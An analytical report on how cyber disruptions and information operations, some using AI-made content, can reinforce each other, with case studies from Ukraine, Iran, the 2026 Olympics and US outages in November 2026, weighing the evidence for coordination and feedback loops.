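# How AI-Enabled Cyberattacks and Information Operations Amplify Each Other

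## What is a combined cyber and information attack?

A combined cyber and information attack breaks or degrades a service through its computer systems and, in the same crisis, misleads the people who depend on that service. An attacker might shut down a city's mobile network while fake accounts spread a story that someone has poisoned the water. Security engineers usually handle the failed systems and propaganda analysts handle the false stories, but the two are worth studying together because each may make the other worse. An outage can leave people without reliable news, and a false story can lead them to overload the services that still work. It is hard to establish how often this happens and how strong the effect is, partly because people use the term "hybrid attacks" for several different things.

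### The terms

A *cyber disruption* is the loss or degradation of a service caused through computer systems. The attacker may destroy data, flood a network with traffic until real users cannot get through, or seize control of equipment. The *Cyber Attack* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is broader and also covers the theft of information. A spy who only copies a hospital's files has therefore carried out a cyberattack but caused no disruption, because the hospital's services keep running. Even a small disruption can matter. EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, describes an attack that took Australia's Home Affairs website offline for about five hours overnight. The hackers reached no data, and the incident mattered mostly because of how it looked.

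An *information operation* is an organised effort to shape what a population believes, talks about or does, often with false content or false identities. The term excludes people who pass on a mistaken warning in good faith. *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) and Cybersecurity* (Magonara and Malatras, 2022), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency, leaves them out because exposure is a sensible remedy against people running a campaign but makes little sense against someone who is honestly mistaken. Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for campaigns that rely mainly on fake accounts. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026) looks for a pattern of behaviour that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and notes that most of it breaks no law. Neither definition requires the content to be false, since a campaign can deceive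 people with genuine documents by choosing which ones to release and when.

Genkin's *Moving Beyond Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) divides such an operation into preparation, execution and exploitation. The operators choose a story, put it in front of an audience (directly or through intermediaries), and then amplify whatever has caught on. Hacking can contribute at any stage, by supplying material beforehand, a channel during execution, or an outage to cite afterwards. Server logs will not show the operation's result, which lies in people's perceptions, confidence and decisions, as *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) stresses.

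A *combined attack* is a cyber disruption and an information operation aimed at the same crisis by one actor or by cooperating actors. The nearest published term is "cyber-enabled influence operations", which Microsoft's *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas* (2024) defines as hacking joined to coordinated, manipulative messaging to shift what an audience thinks or does. That definition includes leaking stolen emails without disrupting any service, which this report does not count as a combined attack. It also assumes that the goal is influence, whereas the actor behind a combined attack may mainly want the outage and use false information to prolong it.

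"Perception hacking" is a borderline case of a combined attack. *Meta cracks down on cyberespionage, warns of 'perception hacking'* (Peterson, 2022) reports Meta's warning about attempts to create unjustified fears over the security of US elections. A group that merely claims to have broken into a voting system has disrupted nothing, so this is purely an information operation. But if officials take the system offline to check, the claim has caused an outage without any hacking.

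A *threat model* sets out who might attack, what steps they would take, which weaknesses they would exploit and what effect the attack would have. Defenders use it to decide what to protect. NIST's *threat modeling* entry defines the practice as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a system. For combined attacks, the model has to include people. A list of weak servers would not show that thousands of frightened callers, none of them attackers, could jam an emergency line.

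An attack is *AI-enabled* if the attackers use AI to find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems, to produce or distribute messages, or both. It counts as AI-enabled even if it fails, for example because nobody reads the AI-written posts. Attackers already use AI routinely for messaging. EEAS detected 540 incidents of information manipulation in 2025, and one in four involved AI tools for making or distributing content. These figures reflect the regions and languages that EEAS monitors, so they are not an estimate of the worldwide rate.

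### How a disruption can help a false story

The outage-to-rumour link covers the ways a failed service makes false stories spread further or seem more believable. The simplest is that an outage creates *unanswered questions*. People want to know why the phones are dead, how long it will last and whether they are in danger. For the first few hours the engineers may not know either, so a false story that names a cause has little competition. The effect is the same whether an accident or an attack caused the outage.

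The same failure may *silence official channels*. If the text-alert system, the agency's website and the call centre all run over the failed network, officials cannot use them to issue a correction. Attackers can also arrange this in advance. *Russia's use of malware to enhance influence operations* includes "directed capacity denial" among the ways hackers prepare for a later influence campaign, a phrase that would cover knocking out a press office just before a rumour appears. An outage that stops officials from publishing may also stop residents from reading the rumour, so it should help attackers most when it is partial, with the official channel down and private chat groups still up.

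Attackers can go further by speaking through *a hijacked channel* that people trust. Magonara and Malatras point out that a more senior compromised account lends a message more legitimacy. They also separate the primary victim, who owns the account, from the secondary victims, who follow it and are usually the people the attacker wants to reach. Ransomware, software that locks a computer until the owner pays, can take over a screen in a similar way. Genkin explains that early versions locked only the files, so a victim might not notice until trying to open one. Later versions disabled the whole machine and filled the display with a note. An attacker who replaces the ransom demand with a political message can stop a service and, in the same act, show the message to people who cannot easily avoid it.

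The last of these aids is *stolen documents*. Ransomware groups now commonly copy a victim's data before locking it, so that they can threaten to publish it. A political attacker can publish such data to embarrass a government or to support a false story with real documents. But *The Simulation of Scandal* (2020), a study of four leaks of hacked material in US politics, concludes that once people discover the hack, the hack becomes the scandal instead of the contents. A leak therefore probably helps a false story most while its origin is still unclear.

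Attackers can use a hijacked account or a leaked file without causing an outage, but both belong here because the break-in that stops a service can also yield them. The evidence about them is also better than the evidence about outages. Magonara and Malatras coded 33 events from January 2020 to mid-June 2022 against two catalogues of attackers' methods, one for hacking and one for disinformation. They found that cyberattacks mostly supplied content and infrastructure at the early stages and contributed less to spreading the message. But they chose events whose apparent motive was to manipulate information, so they would probably have excluded a blackout that happened to set off rumours. In 13 of the 33 cases, they also could not tell which asset the attackers had affected. Their result is rather poor evidence about how outages affect rumours, though it is decent evidence about how propagandists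 use hacking.

### How a false story can deepen a disruption

For the rumour-to-outage link to operate, a false story has to lead people or institutions to act in ways that make a mobile service fail further or recover later. The severity scale in Magonara and Malatras suggests how demanding this condition is. At the lowest level, only the network that launched a story notices it. At the second, the story spreads further but remains talk. At the third, it leads to harmless action, such as a peaceful demonstration, and at the highest, it leads to real harm, such as attacks on people or property. Only stories at the top two levels could affect a service. The great majority of the 33 events rated low or medium, without prominent real-world action.

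One route is through *public demand*. Operators build phone networks, petrol stations and cash machines for ordinary use, when customers arrive at different times. A story that sends everyone at once can overwhelm them without any malicious traffic. Even people who don't believe the story may add to the demand. A driver who thinks a rumour of fuel shortages is nonsense may still fill the tank because they expect other drivers to.

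Another runs through *responders*. False reports can send crews to the wrong address, and a story that repair workers are saboteurs can put them in danger from the residents they came to help. *Over reliant and underprepared* (2026) includes an invented scenario, written for interviews about first responders, in which attackers place false emergency calls reporting gunmen at two synagogues. Minutes later they flood the emergency call centre with junk calls, and minutes after that they begin a physical attack at three locations, while hidden equipment jams nearby radios. Real callers get through late, and more people die as a result. The scenario provides no measurements, but it illustrates how a false story told before an attack can help the attackers by fooling dispatchers, without having to fool the public.

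The remaining route is *needless shutdown*. An operator who believes that intruders have reached a system may switch it off to protect it, which is often the right response to a true warning. A forged warning can cause the same outage without the attacker having to break in. Checking the warning takes time, and if it is real, the delay gives the intruder longer to act.

Published categories only partly capture this direction. *Russia's use of malware to enhance influence operations* describes a class of "influence-enabling attacks", in which interference adds to the social and political impact of a cyberattack. That impact could grow without a deeper disruption, meaning worse performance by the service itself. For example, interference could make people angrier about a power cut without making it last longer.

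### Coincidence, one-way help and a loop

Suppose attackers disable one of a city's two mobile networks at five in the afternoon, and engineers expect to restore it by nine. That evening, fake accounts begin spreading a false story.

Suppose the story is an old smear against the mayor that its operators scheduled weeks ago. It draws about as many readers as it would have on any other evening, and the network comes back at nine. The two attacks happen at the same time by coincidence, and neither affects the other.

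Now suppose the story is that someone has poisoned the water. The water company sends its alerts by text, and half its customers cannot receive them. The denial arrives late and the story spreads further than it otherwise would. The network still returns at nine. Here the disruption has helped the story and got nothing back, which is one-way help. (Help can also run the other way, from the story to the disruption.)

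Finally, suppose the story is that the second network will fail at seven. Residents hurry to call their relatives while they can, and their calls overload the network, which is already carrying extra customers. Calls start to drop, which looks like proof of the story, so more people share the warning and make calls of their own. This is a true loop, because the story worsens the outage, which in turn makes the story more convincing. The loop may still fade if each round is weaker than the one before. That depends on the loop gain, which is the combined strength of the two links.

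These cases need different evidence. Timing shows very little about whether two attacks were coordinated. *Russia's use of malware to enhance influence operations* has a separate category for attacks that run in parallel "without clear operational coordination". Attackers can also lie about timing. According to Microsoft, an Iranian news agency falsely claimed that a cyberattack had happened at the same time as a ground assault. To show that an outage and a story coincided by chance, an investigator would want to find that the story did no better where phones were down than where they worked, and that demand on the networks was normal for an evening with an outage. Failing to find a connection is weaker evidence of chance than these findings would be.

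A claim that one part of the attack helped the other calls for a comparison. To test whether the outage helped the story, a good start would be to compare similar districts with and without service, or to look for records showing that a hijacked account carried the story to most of its readers. To test whether the story helped the cyberattack, investigators can check whether call volumes, dispatch logs and shutdown orders departed from the expected pattern after the story reached the people concerned. They also need some reason to think those people acted because of the story.

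A loop requires both effects to occur in one crisis, in the right order, and the additional failure must then make the story spread further. Two effects on different services do not form such a loop. In the poisoned-water version, shops might run out of bottled water, and the empty shelves might make the poisoning seem more likely. That would be a loop between the story and the shops, but it would not involve the phones.

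Whether two events form a loop does not depend on who caused them or why. An accidental outage and a sincere rumour can form one without any attacker. Even in a carefully planned combined attack, the two halves can have no effect on each other. Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack and with what confidence, requires separate evidence. That evidence is often missing, so an investigator could plausibly demonstrate a loop without ever learning whether anyone intended it. Magonara and Malatras found no attribution for about two-thirds of their events, and every attribution they did find relied on cybersecurity analysis.

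Specialists differ on how much hacking adds to information operations. Libicki, writing about US military strategy, finds it hard to imagine a campaign of cyberattacks without other forms of information warfare, because there is almost never a good reason to hold those back when cyberattacks are useful. Iasiello, in *What is the Role of Cyber Operations in Information Warfare?*, is more sceptical, calling cyber operations "at best a supportive enabler" of campaigns that rely mainly on information. The two positions are largely compatible, since Libicki's argument concerns how often the two kinds of attack occur together and Iasiello's concerns how much cyber operations contribute. If both are right, combined attacks should be common, and most of the help should be modest and run one way, from cyber operations to information operations. Neither argument establishes the stronger claim that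 each amplifies the other in a loop.

In the same invented city, the seven links would look like this:

| Direction | Link | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption helps story | Unanswered questions | Nobody can explain the dead phones, so a post blaming poisoners gets attention. |
| Disruption helps story | Silenced official channels | The water company's text alerts cannot reach half its customers. |
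| Disruption helps story | Hijacked trusted channel | Attackers post the false warning from the mayor's own account. |
| Disruption helps story | Stolen documents | Attackers leak a real list of old network faults as "proof" of a cover-up. |
| Story deepens disruption | Changed public demand | Residents expecting a second failure at seven all make calls at half past six. |
| Story deepens disruption | Diverted or endangered responders | Residents who take a repair crew for saboteurs block the road to a mast. |
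| Story deepens disruption | Needless shutdown | The second operator switches off healthy equipment after a forged warning. |

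## What happened when attackers combined hacking with false messages?

Most of the well-documented campaigns come from two conflicts, Russia's with Ukraine and Iran's with Israel and the United States. In most of these campaigns, hacking helped a hostile message by giving the attackers a channel that people already watched or trusted. There is much less evidence that messages made outages worse. The only such claim among these cases comes from Ukrainian officials, who said it happened to their banks in February 2022.

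### Ukraine, December 2015: dark substations and a jammed call centre

The attackers who hit Ukraine's power grid on 23 December 2015 tried to cut customers off from information as well as electricity, though they seem not to have spread a false story. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction from public accounts, the preparations probably began with deceptive emails in May 2014, about 575 days before the attack. At about 3:30 p.m. that day, operators at one regional electricity company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers at substations. The attackers struck a second company, Kyivoblenergo, at about the same time and a third about half an hour later. Roughly 225,000 customers lost power.

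The attackers had also planned to slow repairs. They overwrote the software in the devices that let control rooms operate the breakers, so engineers had to go to the substations. They scheduled the backup power for phone systems and data centres to switch off. They also made thousands of calls to Kyivoblenergo's call centre, disabling it for three hours, about as long as that company's substations were down. Engineers restored power within six hours by operating the breakers by hand, but the companies were still operating them that way two months later.

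SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that investigators first thought the attackers flooded the power company's call centre to stop customers from reporting how far the outage had spread. They later judged it more likely that the attackers wanted to frustrate customers, who could neither reach anyone nor find out what was going on. Blocking customers' reports could slow repairs, and customers who can't get answers may be more open to rumours, but no one has published a measurement of either effect. The flood of calls cut customers off from an official source of information, but it wasn't a combined attack because nobody told them anything false.

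SANS and E-ISAC rate the impact on the national grid as low, because the outage affected a small share of Ukraine's consumers and lasted only hours. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services soon afterwards. The investigators did not address who was responsible, though they thought the attackers were well organised and well funded.

### Ukraine, February 2022: false texts and flooded banks

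On Tuesday 15 February 2022, nine days before Russia's full-scale invasion, some PrivatBank customers received text messages saying that the bank's cash machines were not working. The bank had not sent them. Ukraine's cyber police denied the story that morning, according to Michigan Public's *Ukraine says government websites and banks were hit with denial of service* (2022). At about three in the afternoon, junk traffic flooded PrivatBank and Oschadbank, two of the country's biggest banks. Their mobile apps and online payments failed for about two hours, according to The Record's *DDoS attacks hit Ukrainian government websites* (2022). NetBlocks (2022), which monitors internet connections, confirmed the loss of service from its own data and reported that Oschadbank's cash machines were also affected. Both banks were stable again by half past seven, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine banks,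 defense sector's sites targeted in major cyberattack*. Half an hour later, a similar flood hit Diia, the government's portal for public services, but its defenders held it off.

The morning's false warning had therefore become partly true by the afternoon. At a briefing the next day, the deputy secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council said the senders wanted people to panic, check their accounts and withdraw their money, which would make them part of "a passive DDOS attack" (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, *Serhiy Demedyuk*, 2022). A DDoS attack floods a service from many machines at once. *Cyberattacks instead of Tanks*, by the Ukrainian government communications centre Spravdi, went further, saying that people did rush to the apps and cash machines and that the extra load made the attack more powerful.

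The mechanism is plausible because a bank can filter out junk traffic but can't turn away its own customers, and each genuine login takes some work to process. However, neither statement gives a number of logins or withdrawals, and both came from a government that had an interest in presenting its enemy as cunning and its own defences as strong. The banks also failed hours after the texts and the official denial, so a rush set off by the texts would probably have peaked before the flood began. Demedyuk's version of the text said the machines would fail that evening, which would fit a later rush better. Michigan Public described the effect on people's access to their banks as "extremely limited", and customers were posting that they could still use cash machines.

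The closest thing to outside evidence is a remark by the technology chief of Cloudflare, which protects websites from floods of traffic. He said that congestion on Ukraine's internet rose around midday, perhaps because people were searching for information. They could have been worried bank customers, or Ukrainians looking for news of an invasion that many people expected the next day. The banks could probably find out by comparing customer logins between the first text message and three o'clock with logins during the same hours on an ordinary Tuesday.

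The attackers may have meant the same flood to make the denials harder to find. Spravdi lists the website of the government's centre for strategic communication among the targets, and The Record adds Ukraine's public radio, whose site stayed up. The attackers did not silence the agencies, which could still post on social media.

Attribution is much firmer for the floods than for the texts. Three days after the attack, the UK government's *UK assesses Russian involvement in cyber attacks on Ukraine* (2022) said that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, was "almost certainly" involved in flooding the banks, but it didn't mention the texts. The Australian Government's *Attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activity against Ukraine* records that the United States and Australia also blamed the GRU. It is reasonable to guess that the same people sent the texts, since the texts named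 PrivatBank, which went down the same day. But an unconnected troublemaker might well have picked PrivatBank too, because it had more than 20 million customers.

### Ukraine, March 2022: a false surrender

A month later, on 16 March, hackers took over the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24 and ran messages in President Volodymyr Zelensky's name, telling Ukrainians to give up their weapons and claiming that he had fled Kyiv. *"Zelenskyy surrender" statement appears on live TV, President reacts* (Petrenko, 2022) is timestamped 12:59 and already includes Zelensky's answer, a video suggesting that the Russians should lay down their weapons instead.

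A deepfake (an AI-made video) of Zelensky repeating much the same message appeared that day. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel said that hackers had posted the video on Ukrainian websites. The file's metadata showed that it was created two hours before the channel uploaded it. That suggests the operators timed the video to go with the hacked ticker, but it doesn't establish that one team produced both.

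The break-in gave the story a national broadcaster's authority, though the story did not help the break-in in return. The added authority had little effect. Ukrainians mocked the quality of the video, and John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that it failed because it was unconvincing and because Zelensky could reply quickly. He could do so because the attackers had taken over one channel but left the president's own channels working. Ukrainian officials had also warned the public to expect such a fake.

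The fake may have been more convincing to Russians. Accounts on the Russian social network VKontakte amplified it, and some commenters there guessed that Zelensky had posted it in desperation and then changed his mind. The broadcaster blamed "enemy hackers", an obvious suspicion in wartime, but the early reports contain no technical evidence for it.

### Iran, December 2023: an AI newsreader on hijacked streams

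In early December 2023, a fake news broadcast interrupted streamed television in the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Canada. An apparently AI-generated newsreader introduced images it described as Palestinians injured or killed by the Israeli military. A group calling itself "For Humanity" posted videos of itself breaking into three streaming services, and viewers' reports matched its claims. Microsoft's *Iran accelerates cyber ops against Israel from chaotic start* (2024) calls this the first Iranian influence operation the company had detected in which AI was a key part of the messaging.

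Microsoft assesses that For Humanity was a cover for Cotton Sandstorm, a hacking group it ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The attribution rests mainly on Microsoft's judgement, although the company follows the group closely. Nobody seems to have measured whether the broadcast changed viewers' minds. It is also doubtful how much the AI contributed, because the attackers gained their audience through the break-in and would have reached the same screens with a recording of a human newsreader.

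Other Iranian operations that autumn used messages to exaggerate hacks. In October, a persona called "Soldiers of Solomon" said it had locked the security cameras at Israel's Nevatim air base, but the footage it released came from a town north of Tel Aviv with a street called Nevatim. Later that month, Cotton Sandstorm sent Israelis bulk texts and emails that boasted of cyberattacks or falsely warned of Hamas attacks on a nuclear site. Microsoft considers such messages more powerful than posts by fake accounts because they arrive directly on a person's phone. This is a judgement about their psychological effect, and there is no sign that the warnings overloaded any service.

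### Israel and Iran, June 2025: a bank, a broadcaster and a fake crowd

The twelve-day war between Israel and Iran had the most concentrated series of hacks and false messages in the record. Times are given in Tehran local time.

| When | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June | Israel begins bombing. A network of fake accounts shares videos of supposed unrest in Iran. |
| 15 June | The same accounts tell Iranians to withdraw their cash, with apparently AI-made footage of queues at banks. |
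| 16 June, about 18:35 | An Israeli air strike hits the state broadcaster during a live programme. |
| 17 June | Hackers destroy data at Bank Sepah and Bank Pasargad. |
| 18 June | The hackers who claimed the Sepah attack also claim one on Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. |
| 18 June, night | Hijackers show protest footage on satellite broadcasts of state television. |
| 23 June, 11:17 to 12:18 | Israel bombs Evin Prison, where Iran holds political prisoners. |
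| 23 June, 12:05 | The fake accounts post an AI-made video of the bombing. |
| 23 June, 12:36 | They start urging residents to go to the prison and free the inmates. |
| 24 June | A ceasefire begins. The accounts pose as Iranians who have not received their salaries. |

The bank attack did the most lasting damage. In Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025), an engineer at the banks' software supplier recalls that nothing was accessible, even at the backup site. Iran International reported that cash machines and online banking at both banks were still largely out of action on 29 June. CyberScoop's *Iran's Bank Sepah disrupted by cyberattack claimed by pro-Israel hacktivist group* reported that a group called Predatory Sparrow claimed the attack on Sepah. An analyst at Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, told Fortune (2025)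 that investigators had repeatedly linked the group to Israeli operatives. These links make an Israeli connection likely but don't show whether the group takes orders from the state.

The next night's television hijack was brief, and Iran International's *Iran's state TV hacked, protest videos aired* (2025) says that it affected only satellite transmissions. Iran's broadcaster blamed Israel, and Ynetnews reported that an emblem of the Israeli military operation was visible in a corner of the screen, though this is weak evidence because anyone can add an emblem. According to the conservative American site Townhall (2025), the on-screen text said that the regime had "failed to protect your money". That line would have meant much more to viewers just after the Sepah attack than just before it, so the hijackers were very probably drawing on the bank outage. They could have got the idea from the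 news, without knowing the people who attacked the bank.

The fake accounts are the best-studied part of the campaign. In the Citizen Lab investigation *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) identified more than 50 on X. The operators created the accounts in 2023 but made 99.5% of their posts from January 2025 onward, mostly during office hours. They also made fake BBC Persian clips and passed off other people's protest videos as footage from their own neighbourhoods.

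The prison video is strong evidence of advance planning. The accounts posted it while bombs were still falling, a minute before the first genuine footage of the aftermath that the researchers could find on X. Several international news outlets mistook it for real footage. A skilled team could perhaps have made the video in a few minutes without advance notice, but Fittarelli and colleagues think this is less likely, and a second, professionally edited video that appeared within an hour of the raid supports their view. They conclude that an Israeli agency or a contractor under its supervision most likely ran the network. A US agency is a less likely candidate, and they do not make a definite attribution.

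The video fooled journalists, but the posts that followed, which urged people to go to Evin prison, did not bring residents there to free anyone. The posts drew almost no reaction, apart from one with 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes.

The posts of 15 June come closest to an attempt to worsen an outage with a message, since a run on cash machines could have weakened the banks two days before the hackers attacked. The machines do seem to have run out of cash. The Daily Hodl's *Hackers Shut Down Bank, Then Target Crypto Exchange for $81,700,000 in Bitcoin* (2025) repeats local reports that most were empty after the Sepah attack, and quotes a man in Tehran who had tried ten. But this evidence is second-hand, and the shortage has better explanations than a few posts with little engagement. People under bombardment want cash anyway, and the failure of a large bank would push some of its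 customers to machines that still worked. To blame the posts, an investigator would need to show that people who had seen them withdrew much more cash after 15 June and before the attack on the 17th. Fittarelli and colleagues do not connect the network to the bank hackers either.

Iran's government then limited internet access. ThaiCERT's *Iran Shuts Down Nationwide Internet Access to Counter Cyberattacks from Israel* reports that a government spokesperson attributed the decision to continuing cyberattacks and enemy drones controlled through the network. This widened the disruption, but the government was responding to real attacks rather than a false story. The fake accounts must also have lost some of their audience in Iran, because fewer people there could open X.

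### The 2026 war: a prayer app and a near-total blackout

Hijackers targeted Iranian television again on 18 January 2026, some weeks before the next war. At about 9:30 p.m., they took over a satellite signal and broadcast a message from Reza Pahlavi, the exiled opposition leader, for about ten minutes. ThaiCERT's *Hacktivist Group Hijacks Iranian State TV Signal to Broadcast Protest Footage* (2026) attributes the hijacking to activist hackers but does not name a group.

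When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, users of BadeSaba, an Iranian prayer-time app, received notifications urging soldiers to lay down their weapons or join the opposition. One began "Help has arrived". According to press reports, Israel was responsible. People had downloaded the app more than five million times, a rough upper limit on how many could have seen the messages. Hackers also defaced news sites, including that of the state agency IRNA. After air strikes damaged the state broadcaster's offices, they took over at least two of its channels and showed recorded speeches by Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu calling on Iranians to rise up. None of this required AI. Any effect on desertion would be very hard to separate from those of the bombing and the killing of Iran's supreme leader.

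Iran's internet connectivity fell to between 1 and 4% of its normal level for more than 60 hours. Monitors blamed both large-scale cyber disruption and air strikes on data centres. Some Israeli sources called it the largest cyberattack in history, but it is difficult to say how much of the blackout hacking caused, because air strikes were hitting the same infrastructure and the Iranian government had restricted the country's internet access eight months earlier. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged that US space and cyber operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensor networks.

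The blackout also hampered Iran's own hackers and propagandists, who needed working connections to reach targets abroad, publish their claims and receive instructions from a leadership under attack. In the first days, state operators inside Iran could do little sophisticated work, and much of the activity shifted to sympathisers elsewhere. By 2 March more than 60 groups were claiming attacks, many of them simple traffic floods and website defacements. So the blackout probably reduced the threat from Iran's best hackers and left a larger number of less skilled ones to carry out attacks.

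The outage must have limited the attackers' messages too. An offline phone can't receive a notification, and a person who does receive one can't forward it. A partial outage helps a false story most, but this one disconnected nearly everybody. Satellite television doesn't depend on the internet, which may be part of why hijacking it remained worthwhile.

### Milano–Cortina 2026: coordinated or just simultaneous?

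Between mid-January and the closing ceremony of the 2026 Winter Olympics in Italy, pro-Russian networks spread fake news reports about Ukraine's team. One imitated the Canadian broadcaster CBC and used cloned voices of real journalists to claim organisers had housed the Ukrainians far from other teams because of past misbehaviour. Another, with Euronews branding, claimed members of the delegation would not go home after the Games. Over the same period, hacker groups including NoName057 flooded Olympics-related websites with traffic.

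Decode39's *Cyberattacks and Infowarfare Targeting Milano–Cortina 2026* presents this as a single coordinated campaign. Its evidence is that the floods "appeared synchronised" with the false stories, but it gives no times for either. The Olympics have a published schedule and a worldwide audience, so two pro-Russian groups with no contact would still be likely to strike in the same weeks.

Better evidence of coordination would be a fake report that mentioned a website failure before it happened, or signs that the hackers and the people spreading false messages shared accounts, servers or instructions. Decode39 offers neither. It treats the lack of a visible central command as typical of such campaigns, which makes the claim of coordination very hard to disprove. The groups may well share sympathies and perhaps sponsors, but the evidence shows only that the attacks and the false messages happened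 at the same time.

As in Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2025, the known use of AI here was in the messages, not the hacking. Russian malware had begun using AI by then, though for a different purpose. *Cyberattacks are increasing in scale and becoming more destructive*, from Lithuania's security service (VSD), dates the first documented case to 2025, when Ukrainian responders found a program that used AI to write its commands for stealing information. The VSD thinks the GRU was probably using it.

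### Do hackers and propagandists really work together?

Sceptics doubt that states can often combine hacking and false messages well. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) argues that covert hacking involves a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, so improving one usually worsens another. Supporting a propaganda campaign requires a lot of speed and control, because the outage has to coincide with the message. The Ukrainian cases fit this argument quite well. The 2015 grid attack was intense, but it took about 19 months to prepare and cut power for only six hours. The 2022 traffic floods hit the banks within hours of the false texts, but did no lasting damage.

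Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded in 2022 that Russian cyberattacks had done little for Russia's war effort after the opening weeks of the invasion. He studied military effects, so his work offers only indirect evidence about propaganda. If Russia struggled to use hacking to help its army, it might also struggle to use it for propaganda. But propagandists can rewrite a text message in minutes to suit whatever the hackers have broken, and an army can't change an offensive that quickly.

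Microsoft found that Iran accompanied every destructive cyberattack on Israel, real or made up, with an online influence operation during the war that began in October 2023. A persona called "Homeland Justice" warned Albania of coming attacks on 20 November, then publicised destructive attacks on its parliament, national airline and telecoms companies in late December. Ukrainian officials say Russia combines cyberattacks and information operations in a similar way. At a February 2022 briefing, Natalia Tkachuk of the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine said that cyberattacks, once used mainly for spying and disruption, had become tools for information operations.

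Most of these operations needed little cooperation, which resolves much of this disagreement. Hackers who break into a television signal can choose what to show on it, so a hijack is almost no evidence of whether separate units can work together. Boasting about a hack afterwards is nearly as easy, since the propagandists only need to hear about it. Microsoft's "every attack" finding may largely reflect this sort of publicity, and many of Iran's early efforts consisted of old leaks and exaggerated claims.

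Preparing a separate message to coincide with a future outage is much harder, and few cases look like that. The Ukrainian bank texts are one, if the GRU sent them. The Albanian warning may be another, though it came a month ahead and would have suited any attack that followed. The Evin video shows that a propaganda team can time its work to the minute when it knows what is coming, but that video was timed to an air raid, not a cyberattack. Microsoft also observes that Iran's pure influence campaigns started faster after 7 October because they did not have to wait for a break-in. On balance, close coordination seems to be rare, as the sceptics argue, though states do seem to try for it, as Microsoft and the Ukrainians say.

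The sceptics are also mostly right that the effects were brief. The hijacks lasted minutes, and the surrender hoax drew a public denial within hours. The main exception is the Sepah attack, which caused a weeks-long outage because the hackers destroyed data instead of blocking access to it. How long they had been inside the bank isn't public, so the case doesn't refute Maschmeyer, whose argument allows for severe damage after slow preparation.

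### Was any of these a loop?

None of the cases shows a true loop. The bank attack of February 2022 comes closest. Officials claimed that the texts added to the load on the banks, but nobody has shown by how much. There is no evidence that the outage in turn made the texts more effective. When the apps failed at three o'clock, people might have decided that the morning's text was true, forwarded it and tried to log in again, but even the officials who alleged a "passive" attack did not say that this happened. If it did, each round was probably weaker than the last, since the banks were back within hours while the floods against other sites continued.

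There is better evidence that the June 2025 hacking helped the messages than that the messages helped the hacking. The hijacked broadcast used the bank failure as an argument against the regime. For the two to amplify each other, the broadcast or the fake accounts would then have had to slow the banks' recovery by driving enough Iranians to withdraw money or keep trying systems that were down. But Sepah recovered slowly because its data and backups were gone, and a calmer public would not have restored them.

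## What did the American outages of November 2026 show?

In mid-November 2026, Americans lost email, flights and banking services within a few days, while a rumour spread that hackers would shut down the internet on the 17th. US officials found no evidence that the outages were connected or malicious, so this was not a combined attack. But the case shows how much outages and false stories can affect each other when nobody is directing both. People spreading the rumour could point to real outages, and the rumour probably led some shoppers to buy generators. There is no evidence that the shoppers, or worried bank customers, caused any further outage.

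### The rumour came first

The rumour that hackers would break into the biggest banks, empty people's accounts and shut down the internet worldwide for three months started before the main outages. KRAKOBIT's *Hackers will wipe the banks and switch off the internet* (2026), an article first published by a small news site on 4 November, traces it to a Portuguese post by an X user called Wesley. He cited an unnamed source on the dark web and admitted it was unconfirmed. Russian-language Telegram channels repeated the rumour on the evening of 2 November. By 5 November it had spread far enough for Kazakhstan's emergency ministry to announce that it had issued no such warning.

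People then attached real events to the story. FEMA, the US disaster agency, had announced in September that it would test the national Emergency Alert System at 2:20 p.m. Eastern time on 17 November. The test was a short radio and television message that would not reach phones or involve the internet, but it gave the rumour an official-looking date. People recast routine government advice to keep 72 hours of supplies at home as "preparation for 17 November". They also added a 27 October post, viewed more than five million times, which claimed that 17 countries and the EU had told citizens to stock up on food. The post was about ordinary civil defence leaflets.

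*Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026), citing fact-checkers at France24, traces the rumour to the alert test rather than to a post on X. Both accounts could be right, since Wesley may have taken the date from the test. Either way, KRAKOBIT was already debunking the rumour eight days before Microsoft's email failed, so the outage can't have created it.

### A bad week with ordinary causes

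| Date in November | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | Telegram channels spread the rumour about the 17th. |
| 5 | Kazakhstan's emergency ministry denies having issued any warning. |
| 12 | Microsoft 365 email fails for almost 24 hours. |
| 13 | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounds flights nationwide for about four hours. Workday, a supplier of business software, also has an outage. Microsoft rules out hackers. |
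| 14 | A TikTok account posts a doctored video of Donald Trump announcing a blackout. A Facebook page posts an AI-made video of stranded passengers. |
| 16 | Chase and other banks have outages. US fact-checkers publish denials of the blackout story. |
| 17 | The alert test is due. The Homeland Security Secretary tells Americans they need not stockpile. The global shutdown does not happen. |
| 20 | Microsoft publishes its full explanation. |

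Apple, United Airlines and the National Security Agency had outages at around the same time. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the website Downdetector counted more outages in the seven days to 16 November than in any other week of the past year, though earlier years had comparable periods.

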